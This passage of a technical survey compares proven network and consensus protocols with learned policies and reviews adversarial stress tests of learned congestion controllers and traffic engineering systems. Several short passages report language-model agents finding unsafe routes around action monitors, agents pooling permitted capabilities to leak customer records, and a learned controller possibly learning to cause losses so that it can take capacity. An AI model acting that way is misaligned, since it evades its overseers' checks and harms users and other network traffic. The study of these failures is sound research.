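|---|---|---|---|
| Copa | One packet of one flow measured a round trip of 59 ms instead of 60 | 8.8 | 95 |
| BBR | Round trips of 40 and 80 ms | 8.3 | 107 |
| PCC Vivace | One flow received acknowledgements only at multiples of 60 ms | 9.9 | 99.4 |

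The ratio was about ten rather than unbounded, and the researchers attribute this limit to noise in their emulator. The theorem does not strictly cover BBR and PCC Vivace, because they also use some randomness, but the effect still appeared.

Designers can avoid this result by letting an algorithm's delay vary by at least half of the expected extra delay, but this makes the connection less steady. A later article, *Congestion control algorithms are not fair* (Arun, 2022), notes that an algorithm might also keep delays bounded without being delay-convergent, though the researchers knew of no existing algorithm that does. The article also discusses fair queuing, in which routers divide the capacity between flows, but this is more expensive to deploy. Like the consensus theorem, the result holds regardless of who or what designed the algorithm, so it also applies to a deterministic neural network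 that settles into a narrow range of delays.

### Guarantees, assumptions and proof methods

The table lists what each proof establishes. BGP appears with the condition under which it does converge.

| Protocol | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Proof method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloodSet | Agreement, validity and a decision after f + 1 rounds | Synchronous rounds; at most f crashes; no lying | Counting: one round has no crash |
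| Paxos and Raft | Agreement under any message delays | Crashes only; servers remember promises and votes | Overlapping majorities, with induction on ballots or terms |
| Byzantine quorums | Any two quorums share an honest server | Fewer than one third of servers faulty | Counting the overlap |
| DUAL | No routing loops, even with stale reports | Positive link costs; reliable, ordered messages between neighbours | A quantity that falls at every hop |
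| AIMD | Two flows converge to equal rates | Same rule and round-trip time; simultaneous congestion signals | The gap halves at each cut and never grows |
| PIBT | No collisions; each robot reaches its goal at some time | Robots move in step; for arrival, every adjacent pair of cells lies on a cycle | Reservations for safety; rotating priorities for arrival |
| Control barrier function | The system never leaves the safe set | Accurate model and state; an allowed command always exists | An inequality on the rate of change of h |
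| BGP | Convergence to a unique set of routes | No dispute wheel among the operators' policies | Failure to converge would imply a dispute wheel |

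## What training a policy can and cannot guarantee

For the three servers, a proof of agreement establishes a statement about every execution σ:

for every σ that the failure model allows, no two servers decide differently in σ.

Training looks for the policy with the highest average score over executions that a simulator generates:

maximise E[R(σ)], where σ comes from the simulator.

R(σ) is 1 if the servers succeed and 0 if they fail. Suppose the simulator picks one of 1,000 equally likely crash patterns, and a policy fails on exactly one of them. Its expected return is 0.999, close to the maximum, but the policy does not guarantee agreement. Hui and colleagues call a protocol that works 99.9% of the time useless. That standard is too strict for some jobs, but it suits a database, where a single disagreement can leave two contradictory records.

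Developers can raise the penalty for disagreement. With a penalty of 1,000, the one bad pattern lowers the expected return by about 1 instead of 0.001, which greatly strengthens the training signal against it. But this effect is proportional to how often the simulator produces the pattern, so if it never does, raising the penalty has no effect. Developers can also train against an opponent that searches for damaging crashes. This brings the objective closer to a worst case, but failing to find a damaging crash doesn't prove that none exists.

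### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a policy fails on one decision in a million, and the system makes a million decisions a day. The policy will fail once a day on average. The probability of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and over a week it is 99.9%.

Testing can bound the failure rate p, but a tight bound takes many runs. The probability of N independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. So after N clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/N (the *rule of three*). In this system, a thousand clean runs are compatible with 3,000 failures a day, and three million clean runs are compatible with one a day. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in a whole year is at most 1%, the tester would need about 110 billion clean runs, or 300 years of operation.

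Language models have the same problem at a larger scale. Evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). If query i produces a bad output with probability pᵢ, the probability of at least one bad output is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). Jones, Tong and colleagues measured these probabilities directly instead of waiting for failures, and extrapolated from the largest ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but they are estimates, and they assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

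The rule of three depends on the same assumption, and an adversary violates it. Suppose a policy fails on one observation in a trillion. A billion test runs will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that observation can send it every time, making the failure rate 100%. A faulty network switch may have the same effect if it keeps producing the same rare pattern of delays.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) calculates how much testing certainty would require. It considers an agent whose memory holds up to L entries, each a whole number from 0 to B, and a tester who can only observe what the agent does in a given situation. The paper constructs a harmless agent that passes through (B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1 different memory states. If the tester checks fewer states than that, another agent could give the same answers in every checked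 state but run a forbidden program in an unchecked one. With ten entries of one digit each, certainty takes 10,000,000,009 checks. The construction is contrived, and real neural networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs. But a tester who relies on that tendency is making an assumption about the network, and confirming it means analysing the network's parameters, which can also take too much computation.

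### Liveness and finite training

Liveness is especially hard to train for because every training episode ends. If the simulator stops after 200 rounds, it can reward servers for deciding within 200 rounds, which is a safety property. Whether they decide after a 300-round network fault has no effect on the score. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that, in general, an agent trained under a time limit has an objective that does not extend beyond the limit. The paper recommends distinguishing episodes that reached a real end from those that ran out of time, and adding an estimate of future reward to the latter. This helps a policy continue sensibly past the limit, but the estimate also comes from finite episodes.

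Discounting creates another problem. As Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, explain, a run that first reaches its goal at step k earns γᵏ, so slow success counts for less than fast success. Take γ = 0.99 and two policies for robots in a corridor:

- The cautious policy always gets them through, at step 100, and earns 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.
- The hasty policy gets them through at step 10 half the time and deadlocks for ever otherwise. It earns 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.45.

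Training therefore favours the policy that deadlocks in half of all runs. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the cautious policy score higher here, but the problem would return if that policy were slower. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a proof by Alur and colleagues that, when the environment's probabilities are unknown, no general translation of "eventually reach the goal" into discounted reward preserves which policies are best, or even nearly best.

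Dropping the discount does not solve the problem either. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives an example with two actions. At each step, one action leads to the goal with a small probability p, and the other leads to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. Always choosing the right action eventually succeeds with probability 1, but the learner doesn't know which action that is until it sees a transition. The probability of seeing one within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With a million steps and p at one in a billion, that is about 0.1%, so the learner will almost certainly have to guess. For any N, some p is small enough to cause this. The paper also proves that an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability after finitely many steps only if some fixed number of steps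 is always enough to determine whether a run meets the objective. This excludes "eventually reach the goal" and also "never reach the dead end", which is a safety requirement over unlimited time.

Hand-written protocols also need assumptions; FloodSet's proof of termination, for example, assumes synchronous rounds. Similarly, learning can regain a guarantee if developers know enough about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the *recurrence time*, roughly how long a run takes to show its permanent behaviour. Given this number, its algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability from a reasonable number of samples. Developers who do not know the recurrence time can compute an upper limit on it using the smallest non-zero transition probability, but this limit may be enormous. For ten states,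 a smallest probability of 0.1 and an error of 5%, it is about 740 billion steps. Many real systems would settle far sooner, but developers would have to show that theirs does.

Palasamudram and colleagues use a guess in place of the unknown smallest probability. Their algorithm runs in stages and halves both the guess and the error it tolerates at each stage. They prove that, with probability 1, only finitely many stages produce a non-optimal policy. But when the last of these stages occurs depends on the unknown probabilities, so the user cannot tell whether it has passed. The guarantee about training is itself a liveness property, and no finite amount of training can confirm it.

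Teams of language-model agents often stop discussing after a fixed number of rounds, which ensures that the discussion ends but not that the agents agree. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) observes that without a formal definition of agreement, such a system cannot distinguish a stable answer from one that the agents share in one round and may abandon in the next.

### Many nodes and new partners

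In Paxos, an operator can replace one server's software without re-examining the others. The correctness proof relies on rules that each server follows locally, such as refusing lower-numbered ballots after promising a higher one, so any program that follows those rules can take part. Policies that train together usually have no such written rules, and each adapts to whatever the others did during training.

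Suppose two robots meet head-on in a wide corridor. In one training run, both learn to keep right, and in another, both learn to keep left. Each team passes every test. If an operator puts one robot from each team in the corridor, they both move to the same side and collide. Updating a fleet a few robots at a time creates this mixture.

Even repeating the same training can produce a different policy, because training starts from random parameters and uses the data in random order. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023), Amir, Maayan and colleagues trained 16 networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, changing only the random seed. All 16 scored highly in training, but 11 did poorly or only moderately well when the researchers placed the cart on a longer platform, away from its usual position. The task has just one controller, so it doesn't test coordination, but it shows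 that test results apply only to the particular parameters tested. After a policy is retrained, it has to be tested again, and so does every partner it works with.

Franco and Gershenson prove that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe in a group. Their agent αₖ sends the number k to its partner and stops. Agent βₖ runs a forbidden program if it receives k and otherwise does nothing. Each is safe alone, but α₁ and β₁ are unsafe together. No list of approved agents can allow every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one. Since α₁ is safe with β₂, and α₂ is safe with β₁, all four agents would have to be on the list, but then α₁ and β₁ would be approved together.

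β₁ would fail a stricter test that rejects any agent that would run the forbidden program in response to some possible message. Hand-designed protocols are similar in that their local rules hold for every message the failure model allows. But Franco and Gershenson also show that two agents can together compute the forbidden program's result if each runs a permitted program and one passes its output to the other. Even perfect checks on individual agents cannot detect this.

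Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a related result, that agents with different capabilities may be able to cause harm together that none could cause alone. For example, if one agent can read customer records and another can send email outside the company, together they can leak the records. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and that security researchers have long known of such combinations. Of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that the precondition is common, but it doesn't measure how often harm results. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) notes the same risk in software updates, where patches validated separately can make a system unsafe when installed together.

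Running more copies of the same policy can also invalidate the evidence that it works. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora with one sender on the simulated link, so it never competed with another sender for capacity during training. They acknowledge that Aurora may treat other traffic unfairly, and that training it alongside TCP could make this worse. Since TCP slows down after a loss, a policy that maximises its reward might learn to cause losses and take the capacity that TCP gives up. Model checking has a similar limit. Hui and colleagues note that checking a protocol for a specific number of processes does not prove it correct for every number, which requires induction.

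Safe individual steps do not guarantee a safe task either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that formally guarantees the safety of a language-model agent's whole plan. Monitors that check actions as they happen cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study, a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes. In most settings, fewer than one task in twenty ended with a correct result and no safety violation. The reviewers rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, so the exact figures may change.

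### Limits that training cannot remove

The one-third bound on Byzantine processes and the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem apply to learned policies as much as to hand-written ones. If a deterministic policy reaches a decision in every execution on an asynchronous network where one server may crash, the theorem implies that either servers disagree in some execution or the policy gives the same answer whatever the inputs. A perfect record of finishing is therefore no reason to expect agreement. Training can usefully shift the failures to executions that rarely occur on the operator's network, but Raft already makes stalls rare while preserving agreement in every execution its failure model allows.

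Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that teams of language-model agents share the defining features of a distributed system. Each agent has only its own context, agents work at the same time and exchange messages, and any of them may fail. They expect many known limits to carry over, but note that classical models assume well-defined kinds of failure. A language model can fail without crashing, by misreading an ambiguous message or returning a plausible wrong answer. Treating such an agent as Byzantine covers every possible error, but the protocol's guarantees then hold only if the number of agents that fail together stays within the fault threshold. If all the agents use the same model, a misleading document could fool them all at once.

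### Why randomised protocols are different

Some respected protocols are also probabilistic. Michael Ben-Or's 1983 protocol uses coin flips to reach consensus in asynchronous networks, but only its termination depends on chance. In each round, the servers exchange their preferences. A server decides on a value only when enough others support it, and flips a coin for its next preference when it receives no clear signal. Because the rule for deciding relies on overlapping majorities, no sequence of flips can cause disagreement.

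That probability differs from a test score in what it averages over:

- Ben-Or: for every adversary in the model, the probability of termination is 1, taken over the servers' own coin flips.
- A learned policy: the probability of success is, say, 0.999, taken over the crashes that the simulator happens to draw.

Even a strong adversary cannot control future coin flips, so whatever it does, the next few rounds will produce a decision with at least some fixed probability c > 0, which depends on the number of servers. After k such stretches of rounds, the probability of still having no decision is at most (1 − c)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. Repetition does not help a deterministic learned policy in this way, because the same inputs and crash pattern produce the same failure every time. A language model usually samples its outputs, so its behavior is also random in a sense, but matching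 Ben-Or's guarantee would require proving a positive lower bound on its chance of success against every adversary.

The proof and the test score also depend on different assumptions. Ben-Or's proof requires that the adversary cannot predict the servers' random numbers, and engineers can build servers that meet this condition. The test score predicts later performance only if future failures follow the simulator's distribution, and no one controls whether they do.

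### When average performance is enough

Average performance affects operators every day, and many of the rules that learned policies replace never had a proof of the relevant property. BGP can oscillate forever, and several delay-based congestion controllers can starve a flow. In Jay and colleagues' test on a 30 Mbit/s link with 1% random loss, Aurora used most of the capacity, while CUBIC left much of it unused. PCC has a worst-case guarantee of no regret, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as the best fixed choice. But in their test on a link whose capacity kept changing, Aurora averaged higher throughput and lower delay than PCC Vivace, a version of PCC. PCC's guarantee also did not prevent the tenfold gap between two Vivace flows in Arun and colleagues' experiment.

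Testing on real equipment can reveal wrong assumptions or programming errors that a proof does not cover. An operator may reasonably prefer a well-tested policy to a protocol whose proof assumes something false about the network.

The amount of testing needed depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a learned policy saves a tenth of a cent per decision compared with the protocol it replaces. If each failure costs $100, a million clean runs are enough to justify using the policy, because even three failures per million would cost only 0.03 cents per decision. If each failure costs $1 million, it takes more than three billion clean runs. A congestion control failure often costs relatively little, because a sender can usually retransmit a lost packet. Contradictory database records and collisions between robots are harder to undo. This calculation assumes a stable failure rate, so it doesn't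 work against an attacker.

### The guarantees at stake

A learned replacement can lose some of the following guarantees and keep others, so each needs its own evidence.

- Safety in every run: the forbidden event never happens in any execution the failure model allows, including those that no test has produced.
- Termination: every allowed execution eventually reaches a decision or a goal, or does so with probability 1 if the protocol flips coins.
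- Fault threshold: the other guarantees hold up to a known number of failed processes. A test that crashes one server in a few ways does not establish a threshold of one.
- Convergence and fairness: the system settles into a stable state, and no participant starves while others prosper.
- Composition: a new or updated process can join without fresh tests of all the others, provided it follows the written rules.
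- Any number of processes: the same argument covers three servers and three hundred.
- Diagnosis: when a proven protocol fails, either an assumption was false or the program did not follow the protocol, so engineers know what to check. A trained network has no comparable list of stated assumptions, and Mieczkowski and colleagues note that failures arising from interactions between agents can be hard to diagnose.

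## Stress tests of learned congestion control and routing

Random tests often miss rare failures, so several research groups now train programs to look for them. One recorded failure refutes a guarantee such as "over any ten seconds, this controller gets at least half the throughput BBR would get", but a search that finds no failures does not prove the guarantee.

### Aurora, Orca and Sage

Jay and colleagues tested Aurora outside its training range in 2019. They trained it on simulated links of 1.2 to 6 Mbit/s with latencies of 50 to 500 milliseconds, then varied one property at a time on an emulated link. Aurora used nearly all the capacity at every speed up to 128 Mbit/s, more than twenty times the fastest link in training. It did poorly at a latency of 1 millisecond because the emulator processes real packets, which adds about a millisecond of noise missing from the simulator. Both conditions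 were outside the training range, and only testing showed which one would cause trouble.

*CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes two later designs. Orca (2020) keeps an ordinary TCP algorithm for quick reactions and adds a learned policy that periodically adjusts the *congestion window*, the amount of unacknowledged data a sender may have in the network. Sage (2023) learns from recordings of many hand-designed controllers instead of from trying its own actions. Like Aurora, both performed well in controlled tests.

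### A search for avoidable failures

A search for the conditions in which Sage sends least would end at a link that is down, where every controller fails. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, search for high *regret* instead, meaning a large gap between what a controller achieves and what was achievable under the same conditions. Let a scenario e be a sequence of link conditions, and let J be the total reward that a controller collects in it. Sage's regret is

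R(e) = J(best reference; e) − J(Sage; e).

The reward in each interval is 0.60 times the delivery rate as a share of capacity, plus 0.25 times the ratio of the link's base round-trip time to the current one, minus 0.15 times the loss relative to capacity.

ReGuard works on two levels. At the outer level, a reinforcement-learning program sets the bandwidth for the next interval and, in some set-ups, the loss and delay. At the inner level, ReGuard runs Sage and three hand-designed controllers (BBR, CUBIC and NewReno) on separate copies of an emulated link and applies the same changes to all four copies at once. The outer program's reward is Sage's regret, measured against the best of the three hand-designed controllers. Operators can restrict the search to realistic conditions, for example by capping the loss rate.

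Hè and colleagues also tested Pensieve, which picks the quality of streamed video, and Park, which assigns jobs to servers. They report that the three controllers lost 43 to 64% of the achievable performance in the scenarios their search found. Sage's mean gap was 63.8%, compared with 1.7% on ordinary traffic, and Park's was 43.5%, compared with 0.3%. The detailed results for Pensieve use a logarithmic scale; the gap they found was about seven times the largest found by any other search method. Even uniformly random link changes produced a mean gap of 40.7% for Sage, so bad conditions for Sage are not hard to find outside ordinary traffic.

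One of Sage's failures occurred on a fast link that lost packets intermittently. BBR kept its throughput close to the link's capacity, while Sage's throughput was 94% lower than BBR's. Sage slowed down sharply after each loss even though the link had spare capacity. CUBIC also makes this mistake, but Aurora largely avoided it.

Another failure follows a sudden drop in capacity from 150 to 5 Mbit/s. Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11 and took 9.15 seconds to regain half of its earlier window, while BBR regained half of its own in 0.05 seconds. A large window is no advantage while the link is slow, since 1,000 full-size packets take more than two seconds to drain at 5 Mbit/s. It is fairer to compare how the two recovered once capacity returned. After the longest slow spell, BBR's window passed 1,000 packets within 0.95 seconds, while Sage's took 1.85 seconds to pass 100.

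In the workloads that ReGuard found, Park sent 76.3% of all jobs to one slow server, even though at least one fast server was idle at 98% of the decisions. A simple rule, choosing the server that will finish the job soonest, sent 80.6% of the same jobs to fast servers.

### What ReGuard's lower bound certifies

Hè and colleagues prove that the scenario their search returns satisfies

R(found) ≥ max R(e) − ε − δ.

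Here ε is how far the search falls short of the highest regret it could have measured, and δ is how far the reference falls short of the best possible one in the worst scenario. If both are small, the scenario the search found is nearly the worst possible. But the proof assumes a value for ε rather than deriving one, and according to the appendix, a particular learning algorithm may not achieve that value.

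Even without that assumption, the largest single gap for Sage, 70.2%, is a lower bound on its worst-case gap. Sage therefore can't be guaranteed to achieve at least half of what the best conventional controller would, but the result doesn't set an upper limit on the loss.

The reference is also more demanding than any real controller, because ReGuard picks the best of the three after seeing how each scenario turned out, while an operator has to choose one in advance. Since Hè and colleagues did not run the same search against BBR or CUBIC, their result does not show that either is safer than Sage. They also left fairness between flows to future work, so their tests could not have revealed starvation, which Arun and colleagues proved possible for many delay-based protocols.

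### Retraining and runtime rules

Hè and colleagues trained Sage further on the scenarios where it had failed. Throughput on the lossy link recovered only partly, and throughput on ordinary benchmarks fell. They attribute this to Sage's use of a single set of parameters to respond to every observation. An update that makes Sage more aggressive after a loss also changes its behaviour in conditions it already handled well. In the worst case, retraining increased Sage's gap on ordinary traffic about fifteenfold.

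ReGuard's own repair leaves the neural network alone and corrects its output. For each state that Sage passed through in a high-regret scenario, ReGuard compares Sage's action with that of the controller that did better, and labels the state "back off", "push harder" or "abstain". A second program then condenses the labels into short rules about Sage's inputs. In words, one of them reads:

- If the loss measurements are among the top 5% of values seen in ordinary traffic, the round-trip time is in the lowest quarter and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth, push harder.

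A short round-trip time suggests that the queue is nearly empty, so congestion is unlikely to have caused the loss. When a rule applies, ReGuard raises or lowers Sage's chosen action by a fixed amount, within set limits. Otherwise, it leaves the action unchanged. The rules increase the time each decision takes from 41% to about half of the 10 milliseconds available.

The first set of rules closed 85.0% of the gap for Pensieve, 80.0% for Sage and 79.1% for Park, and also slightly reduced the gap on ordinary traffic. The rules were less effective on some scenarios from other search tools, closing 22% of the gap for Pensieve and 36% for Park on those from Indago.

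Hè and colleagues then repeated the search against the protected controllers and learned new rules from all the evidence so far. Sage's mean gap fell from 63.8% to 15.3% and then to 3.8%, and a third round made almost no difference. A new search is a much harder test than a replay of old scenarios, but 3.8% is only the gap that this search found with this budget. The rules have not been proved correct, and nothing in them prevents a larger gap. Because the tests did not measure fairness, it remains open whether a rule that sends more aggressively after losses takes capacity from other senders.

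### Learned controllers under manipulated bandwidth

Chen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about learned controllers. Their framework, CCLab, also trains an adversary against each controller. In one experiment the adversary falsifies the controller's estimate of the minimum round-trip time, and in another it changes the link's bandwidth. It never changes the loss rate. They tested two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, and Canopy's training includes formal verification.

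A controller that sends less also creates shorter queues, so lower use of the link may be a reasonable trade-off rather than a failure. Chen and colleagues therefore reduce the adversary's reward whenever the queuing delay falls below its normal level. They let the bandwidth vary between 1 and 96 Mbit/s, but an unrestricted adversary jumped between the two extremes, so they limited the average change per step over a short window to 48 Mbit/s, which still allows large swings.

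With the minimum round-trip time falsified by up to 50%, Canopy's use of the link fell by about 3 percentage points and Orca's by 8, compared with 10 or 11 for Vegas and 15 for BBR. The bandwidth experiment gave these results:

| Controller | Design | Link use, random bandwidth (%) | Link use, worst adversarial trace (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Learned | 89.7 | 82.7 | 7 |
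| Orca | Learned | 95.6 | 83.5 | 12 |
| Vegas | Hand-designed | 65.2 | 48.4 | 17 |
| Illinois | Hand-designed | 98.7 | 80.3 | 18 |
| CUBIC | Hand-designed | 94.5 | 75.7 | 19 |
| TCP LP | Hand-designed | 85.6 | 56.0 | 30 |

The learned controllers' performance fell less, but this advantage depends partly on each controller's baseline. Illinois had the highest baseline in the table and fell 18 points, but on its worst trace it still came within about three points of both learned controllers. TCP LP came last, but it was designed for background transfers that give way to other traffic.

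The learned controllers Orca and Canopy changed their windows far more abruptly than the others, and in step with the bandwidth. Chen and colleagues had expected smoother adjustments to explain the learned controllers' robustness. TCP LP responds to delay, which reflects a queue that built up earlier. When the bandwidth repeatedly rose and fell, the queue grew over several cycles until TCP LP cut its window sharply, and it then recovered too slowly to use the next rise. On the same trace, Orca used 93.3% of the link.

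The results also show that an adversarial search can miss a worse failure than the one it finds. The adversary trained against CUBIC reduced CUBIC's link use to 86.8%, but a trace from the adversary trained against Vegas reduced it to 75.7%, about 11 percentage points lower. That trace obeyed the same limits and kept CUBIC's queue above its normal length. Orca's worst result likewise came from a trace aimed at Illinois.

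Retraining worked better for Orca than for Sage. Chen and colleagues continued Orca's training with one adversarial trace in every five, which raised its link use on the adversarial trace from 85.5% to 91.7%. On ordinary benchmarks, its link use changed by about a percentage point at most, although queuing delay on one rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds. The large share of ordinary traces may have prevented the damage that Hè and colleagues observed, but the controllers and training methods also differed. The test reused the earlier adversarial trace, so it does not show what a new search against the retrained Orca would find.

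### Whether the two studies conflict

| | ReGuard | CCLab |
|---|---|---|
| Learned congestion controllers | Sage | Orca and Canopy |
| What the adversary changes | Bandwidth and, in some set-ups, loss and delay | Bandwidth, or the estimate of the minimum round-trip time |
| What the study measures | Shortfall from the best of three conventional controllers in the same scenario | Drop from the controller's own normal link use |

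The two results are compatible. Sage's 94% shortfall depended on packet loss, which CCLab never varied. CCLab did not include Sage, and it left BBR out of the bandwidth experiment.

The two measures can also give conflicting results for the same run. A controller that is always mediocre has almost no drop in CCLab but high regret in ReGuard. When conditions are hard for every controller, they all have a large drop but low regret.

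CCLab's published figures give a rough estimate of regret. On the trace aimed at Orca, that learned controller used 85.5% of the link, about 10 percentage points less than the conventional controllers CUBIC (95.4%) and Illinois (95.8%), which also kept shorter queues. On the trace aimed at Vegas, CUBIC used 75.7%, about 15 points less than Orca (90.9%). Each kind of controller has weaknesses that the other lacks. Neither study sets an upper limit on the loss for either kind.

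### Q-routing and loops

Learned routing is older than learned congestion control. Justin Boyan and Michael Littman introduced *Q-routing* in the early 1990s. Each router x keeps an estimate Qₓ(d, y) of how long a packet will take to reach destination d if x sends it through neighbour y, and it uses the neighbour with the lowest estimate. That neighbour immediately returns its own best estimate, and x makes the update

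Qₓ(d, y) ← Qₓ(d, y) + η[s + min_z Q_y(d, z) − Qₓ(d, y)],

where s is the time the packet spent in x's queue and on the link to y, z ranges over y's neighbours, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose x's estimate is 30 milliseconds, the packet takes 8 to reach y, and y reports 12. With η = 0.5, the new estimate is 30 + 0.5 × (20 − 30) = 25 milliseconds.

Varadarajan and Ramakrishnan describe this method as a relaxed version of the calculation in RIP and note that it may never find the shortest paths. A router updates only the estimate for the neighbour it is using, so it usually does not detect when another route becomes faster.

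Q-routing also has no protection against loops. As in RIP, a router can act on an old report and send packets to a neighbour whose own route leads back to that router. In Q-routing, either congestion or a failed link can trigger this. DUAL's feasibility condition forbids routers from switching to such a neighbour.

Varadarajan and Ramakrishnan distinguish two goals for routing over many paths. Under *hard reachability*, the routing tables contain every loop-free path and no others. Under *soft reachability*, they contain every loop-free path but may also allow loops. Hard reachability would require each packet to carry a list of the routers it has visited, which could grow too long for a fixed-size header. They therefore settle for soft reachability and let routers choose the next hop at random, using learned probabilities. If a packet has a 50% chance of leaving a loop on each pass, it has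 less than a 0.1% chance of still being in the loop after ten passes.

This resembles the termination guarantee of Ben-Or's protocol, and it likewise needs the chance of leaving to stay above a fixed positive number. Learning can reduce that chance. In one method that Varadarajan and Ramakrishnan discuss, small probe messages called ants travel through the network and adjust the probabilities. If the ants follow the current probabilities, the tables converge to a single route per destination, which leaves no random exit. If the ants choose links uniformly at random, several routes stay in use, so packets can escape from loops, but some always take slower paths.

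### Routing around failed nodes

Recent experiments with learned routing often measure how many packets still arrive after nodes fail in a network that connects processors on a chip. *Resilient Packet Forwarding* (Charrwi and Hussain, 2025) used networks in which each node has four neighbours. With 40% of the nodes down, a learned router delivered about 95% of packets and a greedy one 66%. *Toward Self-Healing Networks-on-Chip* (Charrwi and Hussain, 2025) compared a learned router with a version of odd-even routing on a torus, a grid whose opposite edges connect. With 20% of the nodes down, the learned router delivered 64% of packets and the odd-even router 58%. With 40% down, they delivered 38% and 30%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Adaptive Routing in Eisenstein-Jacobi Interconnection Topologies* (Charrwi and Hussain, 2026) used networks with six neighbours per node. With nine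 nodes down, the learned router delivered 91% of packets and a greedy one 10%.

The baselines account for much of the difference. In the six-neighbour study, the greedy router sends each packet to the working neighbour nearest to the destination and drops it if no working neighbour is nearer than the current node, so a short wall of failed nodes can block delivery. The odd-even version moves packets along one axis and then the other, and drops a packet if failures block both directions along an axis. The learned routers are trained to make detours, because the reward adds about 100 points for delivery, subtracts 50 for a collision with a failed node, and subtracts only 1 for each extra hop.

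A better comparison is Dijkstra's algorithm, which has a complete map of the working nodes and finds a path whenever one exists. No router can deliver more of the same packets under the same failures. Yet the 2026 study reports delivery rates of 52 to 54% for Dijkstra's algorithm and 91% for the learned router, so the two results cannot come from the same packets and failures.

The 52 to 54% figure for Dijkstra's algorithm is also implausibly low. Each node has six neighbours, so it takes six failures to cut off even one working node. After nine failures, the algorithm should still deliver most packets between working nodes, and usually all of them. One possible explanation is that the figure counts packets whose source or destination had failed. In a 37-node network, the size that Charrwi and Hussain use as an illustration, two randomly chosen nodes would both be working after nine failures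 in 57% of cases. The experiment shows that the learned router beats the greedy one, but not how close it comes to the best possible result.

The torus study does not compare its results with full-information routing. Its abstract gives a delivery rate above 90% until 30 to 40% of the nodes fail, which contradicts the 52% the study reports at 30% failure. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because a large square grid breaks into disconnected pieces when about 41% of its nodes fail at random.

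Delivery rates also don't measure freedom from deadlock, which is the reason for odd-even routing. A packet on a chip occupies a buffer while it waits for the next buffer to become free. If several packets wait for each other's buffers in a ring, none can ever move. Odd-even routing forbids certain turns so that no such ring can form, and a learned router that may turn anywhere loses this guarantee. Charrwi and Hussain trained theirs on episodes with one packet each, where packets could not deadlock with each other, so the router could not learn from its reward to avoid deadlock.

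### Paths that cannot loop

A fixed filter can restore loop freedom. The greedy router in *Resilient Packet Forwarding* skips every node that the packet has already visited, so the packet can never return to a node, regardless of how the router ranks the remaining neighbours. The same filter would therefore work for a learned ranking. But the packet must carry a record of the nodes it has visited, and it cannot turn back from a dead end.

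Traffic engineering divides the traffic between two sites over several paths, and it usually avoids loops without such a history. Software computes a few loop-free paths for each pair of sites in advance, and a learned model chooses only how much traffic to put on each, so it cannot create a loop, whatever its parameters. A central controller makes these decisions, so this is not strictly a distributed protocol, but it replaces part of what routers would otherwise compute together.

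The shares can still overload a link. Earlier learned systems dealt with this by scaling down all traffic until every link was within its capacity. *NeuroRisk* (Mao, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example in which a link with a capacity of 1 receives a load of 1.5. The system divides all traffic by 1.5, so a separate link that carries 100 units loses 33 of them. NeuroRisk's neural network instead outputs the fraction of each link's capacity to reserve, so the total load on a link cannot exceed its capacity. This guarantee holds for any parameters, so retraining cannot break it, but it does not cover how much traffic gets through.

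### Worst-case gaps in traffic engineering

Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026) tested two learned systems, LMTE and Teal, in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*. LMTE gives a language model a prompt and an encoded description of the network and its recent traffic, then converts the output into traffic shares. Teal uses a smaller neural network followed by a repair step. The researchers trained both on the same 20,000 generated traffic patterns for B4, Google's network between data centres. Both systems scored above 99.5% on patterns held back for testing.

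The search tool, LENS, starts from a valid table of demands between sites. A reinforcement-learning program edits the entries, and its reward is the gap between the traffic that an optimal solver can route and the traffic that the tested system routes. After a broad search, LENS freezes the entries that contribute most to the gap and continues with the rest. It needs no access to the tested system's parameters and can keep the demands within limits that an operator sets. In one version of the test, no single demand could exceed the largest in the training data, and total demand could not exceed the largest total in that data.

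| System | Largest gap without limits | Largest gap within the training limits |
|---|---|---|
| LMTE | 57.5% | 15.4% |
| Teal | 64.7% | 9.4% |

The gaps are percentages of the network's total link capacity. Even within the limits, where every demand was of a familiar size, an unusual combination of demands caused a substantial loss. The figures do not show whether the language model is safer than the smaller network, because which system has the larger gap depends on the limits, and each figure is only the largest gap found in five runs of the search.

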